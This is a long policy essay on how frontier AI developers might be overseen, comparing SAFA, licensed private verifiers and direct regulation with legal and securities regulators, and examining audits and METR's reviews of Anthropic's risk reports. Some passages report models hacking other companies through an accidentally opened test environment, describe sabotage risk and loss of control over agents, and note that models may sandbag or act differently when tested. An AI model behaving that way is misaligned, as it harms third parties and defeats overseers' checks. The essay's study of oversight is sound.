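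Revoking FINRA's registration is a much less believable threat, because no other body is ready to supervise its members. In that respect FINRA resembles the SRA. But the SEC has thousands of staff and also regulates brokers directly, so it depends less on FINRA for information than the LSB does on the SRA.

An AI regulator that reported to the SEC would not automatically get these benefits. The SEC knows a great deal about brokers but very little about whether an AI model could help someone make a virus, and an overseer that doesn't understand a safety test can do little more than check that the paperwork is in order. The administration had also not decided what the SEC's role would be.

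### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The administration's plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough internal support (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

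OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), appears not to have launched by early December.

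As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. It would also decide who is qualified to audit AI developers. The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to do enough.

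The companies have not said how SAFA would enforce its standards or settled who must join, the two things that would matter most to an overseer. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If membership is voluntary, a company can avoid a standard it dislikes by staying out, an option solicitors do not have.

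The people the group has considered to lead or advise SAFA include Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. It had not yet approached everyone on the list. Another possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, is a respected safety researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. The LSB's rules would not let someone in a similar position, such as a member of the Law Society's council, help to regulate solicitors, however well qualified.

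SAFA as planned is closer to the Law Society before 2007 than to the SRA. The companies that have to follow the standards would set up the body, choose its first leaders and presumably pay for it. Clementi thought outsiders had no good reason to trust the Bar's restrictive rules, even if the rules were sound. Outsiders would likewise have no good reason to trust SAFA if it decided, for example, that a two-week safety test was long enough.

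SAFA could still be useful. Common standards would make developers easier to compare, which is very hard when each writes its own framework. SAFA could also be the front-line body that AI lacks, and Congress could later put an overseer above it. The companies could prepare for this now by giving SAFA a majority of board members from outside the industry and letting those members choose their own successors. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes a continuing worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

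It also suggests that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as safe. This is stricter than the English system, in which solicitors fund the SRA, which writes their rules. The stricter approach makes sense for AI because so few companies would be paying that Google could influence SAFA by threatening to leave, whereas no single solicitor contributes enough to influence the SRA.

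### Private verifiers with a government licence

In the second design, private firms do the assessment but answer to the government. The idea comes partly from Hadfield's regulatory markets. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a version called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, describes the states' progress so far.

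Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law passed in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the company can use an IVO's certificate in its defence but can still lose.

Under California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have accredited private standard-setters, and developers that met their standards would have been protected from some lawsuits. The bill failed this session, but similar ones are likely to follow. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

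A shield from lawsuits is a risky reward because, if the standard turns out to be too weak, the people harmed can't sue. Connecticut's version is safer because a court can still decide that a certified company was careless.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make hiring an IVO compulsory. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As introduced that month, it would cover developers that over the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs.

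To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safety framework and practices were good enough, and would have to send the report to the government and the developer at the same time. The SRA, by contrast, was able to comment on a draft of the Berkeley Partnership's audit before the LSB saw the final version.

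The bill combines IVOs with government enforcement. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Other breaches would cost up to $1 million a day. If such a breach lasted a year, it could cost $365 million, which is about a fifth of annual revenue for a developer just above the bill's revenue threshold but a much smaller share for the largest developers.

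The table compares the four bodies. It uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and SAFA's entries reflect the plans reported in September.

| | SRA | FINRA | SAFA | An IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Its own board | Member firms elect some directors and the board appoints the rest | The founding companies, at least at first | Its owners |
| Who pays? | Mostly solicitors and exam candidates | The brokerage industry | Presumably the AI companies | The developer that hires it |
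| Who approves its rules or methods? | The LSB | The SEC | Nobody outside | The Under Secretary |
| Who can remove it? | The Lord Chancellor can cancel the Law Society's designation if the LSB recommends it | The SEC | Nobody outside | The Under Secretary can revoke its licence, and the developer might hire a rival |

The Under Secretary would do roughly what the LSB does, but with two advantages. Unlike the legal regulators that Parliament named in the 2007 Act, an IVO would have to show that its methods worked before it started. The Under Secretary's department could also act against a dangerous model without first persuading the IVO to, whereas the LSB has to work through the SRA even when the SRA is at fault.

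The bill's sponsors have since revised it. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports for the most advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), the new version would leave stronger state laws in force. It still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Developers may need auditors before Congress decides anything. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither SAFA nor any federal licensing system is likely to be ready by then to establish which auditors are qualified.

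### Should a developer choose and pay its own verifier?

Under the bills and laws that use IVOs, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers regards this as the main flaw in the approach. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement before 2008. The banks that created mortgage investments paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if one was too strict.

The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few customers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If a state licensed five IVOs to serve them, each would have one client on average. An IVO that lost its only client would be out of business, whereas an accountancy firm can survive losing one difficult client.

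The FRONTIER Act is meant to deal with this. The Under Secretary would write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent. Most importantly, the Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for an IVO to lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

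This is an improvement on the oversight of credit rating agencies, whose methods US officials were not allowed to regulate. It would give an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to report every problem it could think of. An IVO that recommended 200 changes could later point to whichever one the developer had ignored, and officials would struggle to tell which of the 200 were urgent. The threat also depends on the government finding out that a model is unsafe, which may not happen until the model hurts someone.

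AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An IVO that misses a danger may lose its licence and its fees, but an insurer has to pay the victims. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion of harm and thinks there is a 1% chance of a claim each year. It would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If the true chance was 5%, it would lose an average of $40 million a year at that price, so it would want to examine the developer carefully before setting the premium. The developer would also have a reason to become safer, since halving a 1% risk would save it about $5 million a year.

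Relying on insurers works best for harms of moderate size. An insurer with $1 billion at stake loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It could also collect premiums for years before anyone learned that it had misjudged the risk of a rare catastrophe. It would also need to know how dangerous the models were. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this is difficult today because no trusted third party can tell insurers. The argument is reasonable, although Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which wants more IVOs.

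Insurers could choose the verifiers. An insurer wants an accurate assessment because it pays for mistakes, whereas a developer may only want a favourable one. For the largest risks, where insurance gives little incentive, a government could assign each developer a verifier and fund it through an industry levy, much as solicitors pay for the SRA.

### Boeing and the problem of borrowed expertise

Changing who pays would not solve everything, because an overseer can still depend on a company for information. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing manage the safety checks and relied on it to say what needed attention. Boeing had not shopped around for a lenient inspector, and the regulator still had the legal authority to ground the plane.

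Freedman and Hadfield cite Boeing as a company that can't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. That is true in law, but the 737 MAX shows that the law may achieve little when most of the expertise is inside the company. AI expertise is similarly concentrated, so an IVO would probably recruit from the companies it assessed, and its staff might hope to go back. SAFA would depend even more on the companies' own researchers.

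Freedman and Hadfield answer that a market for verification would gradually move expertise out of the labs. They name METR, Apollo Research and several other organisations that already have much of it. They also show why outside checks are needed. In July Anthropic disclosed that a contractor's mistake had given a test environment internet access some months before, and that its models had used the connection to hack three other companies. Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. An IVO with access to those records might have found the break-ins sooner, but only by searching them itself. If it had just asked Anthropic for a list of incidents, Anthropic would honestly have said there were none.

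Access also creates risks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that audits in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version lets developers impose reasonable security rules on an IVO, but the IVO must disclose in its report any limits on its access. Espionage is a greater worry, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body that sees every company's models before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Having several IVOs would leave each with less information but give spies more targets.

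### Antitrust law and smaller rivals

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of using safety to form a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the biggest companies writing them, according to The Straits Times.

Gomez has a commercial interest in saying this, but the danger is real. If SAFA required every developer to run $50 million of safety tests, Google could easily pay, but a smaller company might have to give up. The tests might still be worthwhile, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the companies that set the standard would also benefit from having fewer rivals.

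US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. An agreement to use the same test for biological weapons risk is fairly easy to defend, especially if any company can use the test. An agreement to delay new models is harder to defend, because customers would have to wait for better products. This matters for Hassabis's proposal because the standards body was supposed to coordinate a slowdown, among other things.

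Government supervision can help with the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the exchange could fix its members' commission rates despite antitrust law, largely because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. SAFA could not make that argument without an overseer, so by going ahead without one, the companies may have made it legally harder for SAFA to do anything ambitious. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption, but that would give the largest companies a privilege without giving Congress any control in return.

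### What does the constitution allow?

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, has examined whether a "FINRA for AI" would be constitutional. In his abstract, reproduced in the Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts a lot of regulatory power. The case is that the government knows less about AI than the companies do and moves too slowly, and that other countries might trust an independent body more than the US government. But he warns that supporters of this kind of regulation may underestimate both its constitutional problems and its history of failure.

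The best-known constitutional problem is that Congress can't give government power to a private body that nobody in government controls. Private bodies can advise officials and do work for them, but officials must keep the final say. Brokers have used this argument against FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

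The ruling suggests that a private AI regulator could recommend blocking a model but that a public official should make the decision, or at least be able to review it before it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, because an IVO refers a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce and cannot ban it. SAFA avoids the problem for now because it would have no government power. The problem would arise if Congress later made SAFA's approval a legal condition of releasing a model but did not have a public official oversee SAFA.

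So the constitution and antitrust law both favour having a public overseer, quite apart from whether one would make AI safer.

### Should the government do the job itself?

Two other proposals in Congress would rely mainly on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

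Both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They would largely do without an intermediary. Officials would do the checking, so a developer could not choose a friendly examiner or threaten to stop paying. In Clementi's terms, the proposals are closer to Model A, a single authority. He thought this model might suit someone starting without established professional bodies, which AI does not have.

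The small number of developers also strengthens the case for direct regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier labs. The LSB can leave the daily work to the SRA because there are thousands of law firms, and five AI companies have less need for such a hierarchy of regulators.

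Many campaign groups also want the government in charge. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate, urging it to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. They did not rule out private auditors, but said audits must be compulsory and independent.

One of direct regulation's two serious weaknesses is that it depends on who is in power. President Trump has called warnings about the risks of AI "hoaxes", and a regulator whose leaders shared that view would approve almost anything. A different administration might block a model to punish a company it disliked. Private verifiers give some protection, because an official who wanted to ignore a danger would have to explain away an expert report. That protection is limited under the FRONTIER Act, though, because a political appointee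 would license the verifiers.

The other weakness is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring government checks before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. If CAISI has enough testers for two models a month and companies release four, it must either delay two or check all four badly. The government could fill the gap by choosing and paying private testers itself. This would keep much of the outside expertise that supporters of IVOs want, and the testers would not depend on developers for their income.

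## What would certifying a safety framework involve?

Whoever checks AI developers, whether officials or private firms, has to decide what a certificate would mean. It could answer any of three questions:

- Is the framework adequate? That is, does it cover the right dangers, and are its thresholds and safeguards strict enough?
- Does the developer follow it?
- Does following it actually reduce the risk?

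Suppose a developer promises to test every new model on 100 biology questions, and to add a filter against dangerous requests if the model gets more than 80 right. Its latest model gets 85, so the developer adds the filter and keeps careful records. A reviewer would find that the developer had followed its framework. But the framework is inadequate because the questions test only textbook knowledge. It would not require a filter for a model that got 75 but could talk a beginner through a failed experiment. The filter also does little to reduce the risk if anyone can get past it by asking in another language. A news report that the developer had passed a safety audit would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

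In legal services, the LSB considers whether rules are good enough when it approves changes to them, and the SRA checks whether law firms follow them. It is harder to tell whether the rules work. The audit of the SRA's reforms found that the SRA had completed most of the steps, but this did not prove clients were safer.

### Does the developer keep its promises?

Whether a developer follows its framework is the easiest of these things to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outside reviewer could do it. The paper focuses on reviews that companies commission voluntarily and leaves the adequacy of frameworks to separate work.

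The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and handling secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses, and legal privilege may protect what they find, which could encourage a company to be frank but could also keep the findings from the public. The other candidates are consultancies, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, though the AI auditors mostly deal with everyday uses of AI. A company could also combine reviewers, for example by hiring an accounting firm that subcontracts some of the work to an evaluation firm.

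Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. If a framework promises that a safety team will approve each release, the tiers might reveal different things:

- Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, would show that the team exists.
- Procedural evidence, such as an approval email, would show that the team approved this release.
- Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, might reveal that the team had one hour to read 200 pages of results.
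- Technical evidence, such as system logs, might reveal that the model was already running when the email arrived.

The reviewer then needs a way to grade what they find. The simplest method is to mark each promise as kept or broken, but many promises are too vague for that. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with conditions that would trigger consultation.

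A developer can also turn each promise into specific controls before the review. Suppose it has promised to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. It might put two named people in charge of monitoring it and review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer would then check a random sample of these controls. This makes the findings clearer, although a developer that writes its own controls can choose ones that are easy to meet.

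Reviewers also need staff to be frank. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because a successful release would make them richer. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protections can help. Some employees will tell an outsider about problems they have not raised with senior managers.

After the review, the company could publish nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with its planned fixes. It could also tell officials and large customers more than it tells the public. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review:

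| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What evidence do they see? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they grade it? | Against the framework as written | Against a short set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
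| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result, and key outsiders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and key outsiders get detailed results |
| Does a bad result delay anything? | No | Yes, until the company complies in a few key areas | Yes, until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

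Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review. The minimalist version would do very little for the public, because even if the accountants found a serious breach in the board minutes, outsiders would learn only that a review had happened.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises an outside compliance review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic appears not to have published the result of one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on what they promise in their frameworks about outside audits, whether or not they had hired an auditor. The Emirati technology company G42, which promises annual audits, got 90%, Anthropic got 75% and OpenAI got 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI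 got 10% each.

### How much would an auditor need to see?

An auditor needs more than a company's paperwork to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, meant to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from more auditing.

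| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | How much confidence the audit gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | No glaring problems in that system, if the company has told the truth |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Deeper access to the main systems, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas examined, but sophisticated fraud could go unnoticed |
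| 3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The inner workings of every model, and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Training data, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

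For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. Some assessments had reached level 1 by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

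They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million a year, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to level 2.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the danger. The public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The company may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Even if the chatbot has excellent security, a thief may be able to copy the model's weights from a research server and run them without any filters.

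The industry's own account is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the practices of the leading developers that belong to this industry body. It treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement, and describes three uses for it:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests.
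- Robustness means testing the model by different methods, including attempts to break its safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer skills it lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses.

Supplementation may improve safety, but it does not provide an independent check, because the outsider is helping to do the work.

The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and expects developers to decide when to involve them and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and to be free to widen an inquiry as they learn more. A company that decides what information is necessary can steer assessors away from its weakest point, though the Forum is right to worry about secrets. The Forum also acknowledges that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as biased scoring, which is a good reason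 to give assessors enough information to repeat the tests.

### What have outside reviewers done so far?

METR has done much of the published work. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this "sabotage risk" and judged it very low but not negligible. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with that judgment. Because METR was checking Anthropic's argument rather than building its own, it was less likely to find a danger that Anthropic had not considered.

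Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR published a review about a month later. METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic sent METR a revised version during the review, and METR expected the public report to follow it.

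METR also spent about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, reviewing one section of Anthropic's broader February Risk Report. The section covered the risk that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic gave METR an internal review, some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research, and details of a staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

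METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing, and METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. Under its current policy, Anthropic allows reviewers in a full external review to publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic, except confidential information. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, which looks short given that METR's review of one section took seven weeks.

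METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that companies might lose control of AI agents working inside them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered the four weeks to 16 March. The pilot was closer to an audit of how companies use AI than to a product test.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar.

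METR's reviews were useful, but it did not certify any company's framework. It mostly assessed claims about the risk from particular models, and it did so because the companies had agreed to the reviews.

### A worked example

METR's review of the section on automated research shows how a reviewer might examine one clause of a framework. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. Under the current wording, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

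In its February report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

Ideally, a reviewer would have a test that is easier than the dangerous task and that the model still fails. But most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could be doing an entry-level researcher's job within three months.

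Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the others, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also noted that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the result.

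The wording of the question weakened the survey further, because the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, Anthropic could have reported that they unanimously considered it "unlikely".

**The standard.** METR rated the reasoning and the presentation of evidence for the main claims. It used three grades: sufficient, significant issues and critical issues. An issue was critical if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR also stated separately whether it agreed with each claim.

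**The verdict.** A reviewer could reach at least four verdicts on a claim like this:

- The developer's evidence supports it.
- It is probably true, but the developer's evidence does not establish it.
- It is probably false.
- The reviewer cannot tell.

METR concluded that the claim was probably true but that Anthropic had not established it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research, though it had been public for months. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone.

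METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, which would fix the miscount but not the survey's weakness. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, more neutral wording and an option for a probability below 1%.

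Anthropic might well have passed a compliance review here, since it had assessed the model, published a report and explained its reasoning. But a simple pass would have hidden the most useful finding, that the method could not be relied on to detect a more dangerous model.

### How far could anyone trust a certificate?

#### No agreed level of acceptable risk

A reviewer might estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and still not know whether to pass it, because there are no widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. The reviewer can report the risk and leave elected politicians to decide how much is acceptable. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues would judge each company by its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

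The LSB also has to rely on its own judgement, because Parliament did not rank its objectives. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. That would be certification of adequacy, and notably a developer recommends it.

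#### Immature tests

A test may measure the wrong skill, and a model may deliberately underperform or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

A developer can take precautions whenever a test cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic did something like this when it promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its judgement that they were below the threshold. Reviewers can also test a model in several independent ways. Agreement between the results is reassuring unless the model can fool all the tests in the same way.

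#### Confidential information

Reviewers can leak secrets or become targets for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One.

Companies can reduce this danger by making reviewers work on monitored computers in secure rooms, recording which files they open and giving each person access to only part of the material. Outsiders then have to trust the reviewer about evidence they cannot see. The reviewer can help by saying whether the hidden material mattered. In its four-company assessment, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

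#### Few qualified reviewers

METR carried out all the reviews described above, but it could not review every new model from every developer. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. A lead auditor with no such shares could hire specialists for narrow tasks and make them disclose their interests. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled industry fund that would choose and pay the assessors. This could give new organisations a steadier income.

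Rapid growth could also bring in bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an independent body to set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials if necessary. The United States created such a body for the auditors of public companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Overseeing auditors is much closer to the LSB's job than testing models is, and a small staff could do more of it.

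#### Certificates that go out of date

On 8 May, METR published its review of the automated research section and had to note that its conclusions did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even without a new model, a change to a filter or a tool could make an audit misleading within days.

A certificate could name the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse when any of them changed materially. Aviation and information security already have rules of this kind. Deciding which changes are material would be difficult. If every small update counted, the certificate would lapse constantly, but a more lenient rule might miss an update that made the model dangerous.

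#### False reassurance

A reviewer who wants to keep a client may be too generous, and even a careful review can miss a breach. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also have reputations to protect, and that companies can avoid hiring a reviewer who sells them other services. Both help, but concern for their reputations didn't stop credit rating agencies from giving overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

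The public may also read too much into an honest result. Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its level of assurance, what the auditor left out and any reservations. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. Under these rules, the developer with the biology exam could still get a certificate for following its framework, but the certificate would have to state that nobody had checked whether the exam measured the right skill or whether the filter worked.

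## Should an overseer be able to override a developer's own safety rules?

If a reviewer finds a framework inadequate, the developer can keep using it unless someone has the power to override it. Overriding means changing, suspending or replacing a developer's rule, or a decision made under it, without the developer's consent. An overseer could do this in four ways, and the LSB has rough equivalents of three of them.

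| What the overseer would do | Nearest LSB power | Main limit on the LSB's power |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to let a developer weaken a rule | Approving rule changes | The LSB needs one of the grounds listed in the Act to refuse |
| Order a developer to strengthen a rule | A direction | It takes at least 42 days, plus time for advice |
| Stop one release | None | The Act forbids directions about a specific case |
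| Take over the safety decision | An intervention direction | It takes at least 56 days, plus time for advice, and milder powers must be inadequate |

The case for letting an overseer override a developer's safety rules is strongest when the developer wants to weaken a rule. It is weakest when the overseer would have to make the safety decision itself.

### How far do the LSB's powers reach?

When a legal regulator applies to change a rule, the old rule stays in force until the LSB approves the new one. Under Schedule 4 to the Legal Services Act 2007, the LSB has 28 days, extendable to 90, to approve the change or warn that it may refuse. If it does neither in time, the change is approved automatically. A warning gives the LSB another 12 months to decide, extendable to 18. If it hasn't decided by then, the change is also approved automatically.

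The LSB gave its first such warning over the Bar's cab-rank rule, after using all three months it had to consider the application, according to Legal Futures' *LSB issues Bar Standards Board with warning notice over cab-rank rule changes*. Most applications go more smoothly. For example, the SRA applied on 29 May 2026 to change its consumer protection rules. The LSB extended its deadline to 26 August but approved the change on 31 July, according to the Legal Services Board's *Closed applications* page.

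If the LSB directs a regulator to strengthen a rule, the change doesn't need separate approval, so the LSB doesn't have to consider the same rule twice.

An overseer modelled on the LSB would find it harder to stop a single release. When the SRA decides whether a solicitor has broken a rule, it applies a general rule to particular facts. A developer does much the same when it decides whether a new model has crossed a threshold. The Legal Services Act lets the LSB give directions about all disciplinary cases and similar proceedings, or a class of them, but not about a particular one. An AI overseer with the same limit could tell a developer how to assess every model but could not stop it releasing a particular model. The overseer might try to define a class that contained only one model, though a court could well treat that as an attempt to evade the limit.

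The limit helps to protect lawyers from political pressure, but AI companies need that protection less. A company whose product is late loses money, not the right to practise a profession. A single release could also do far more damage than a single disciplinary case.

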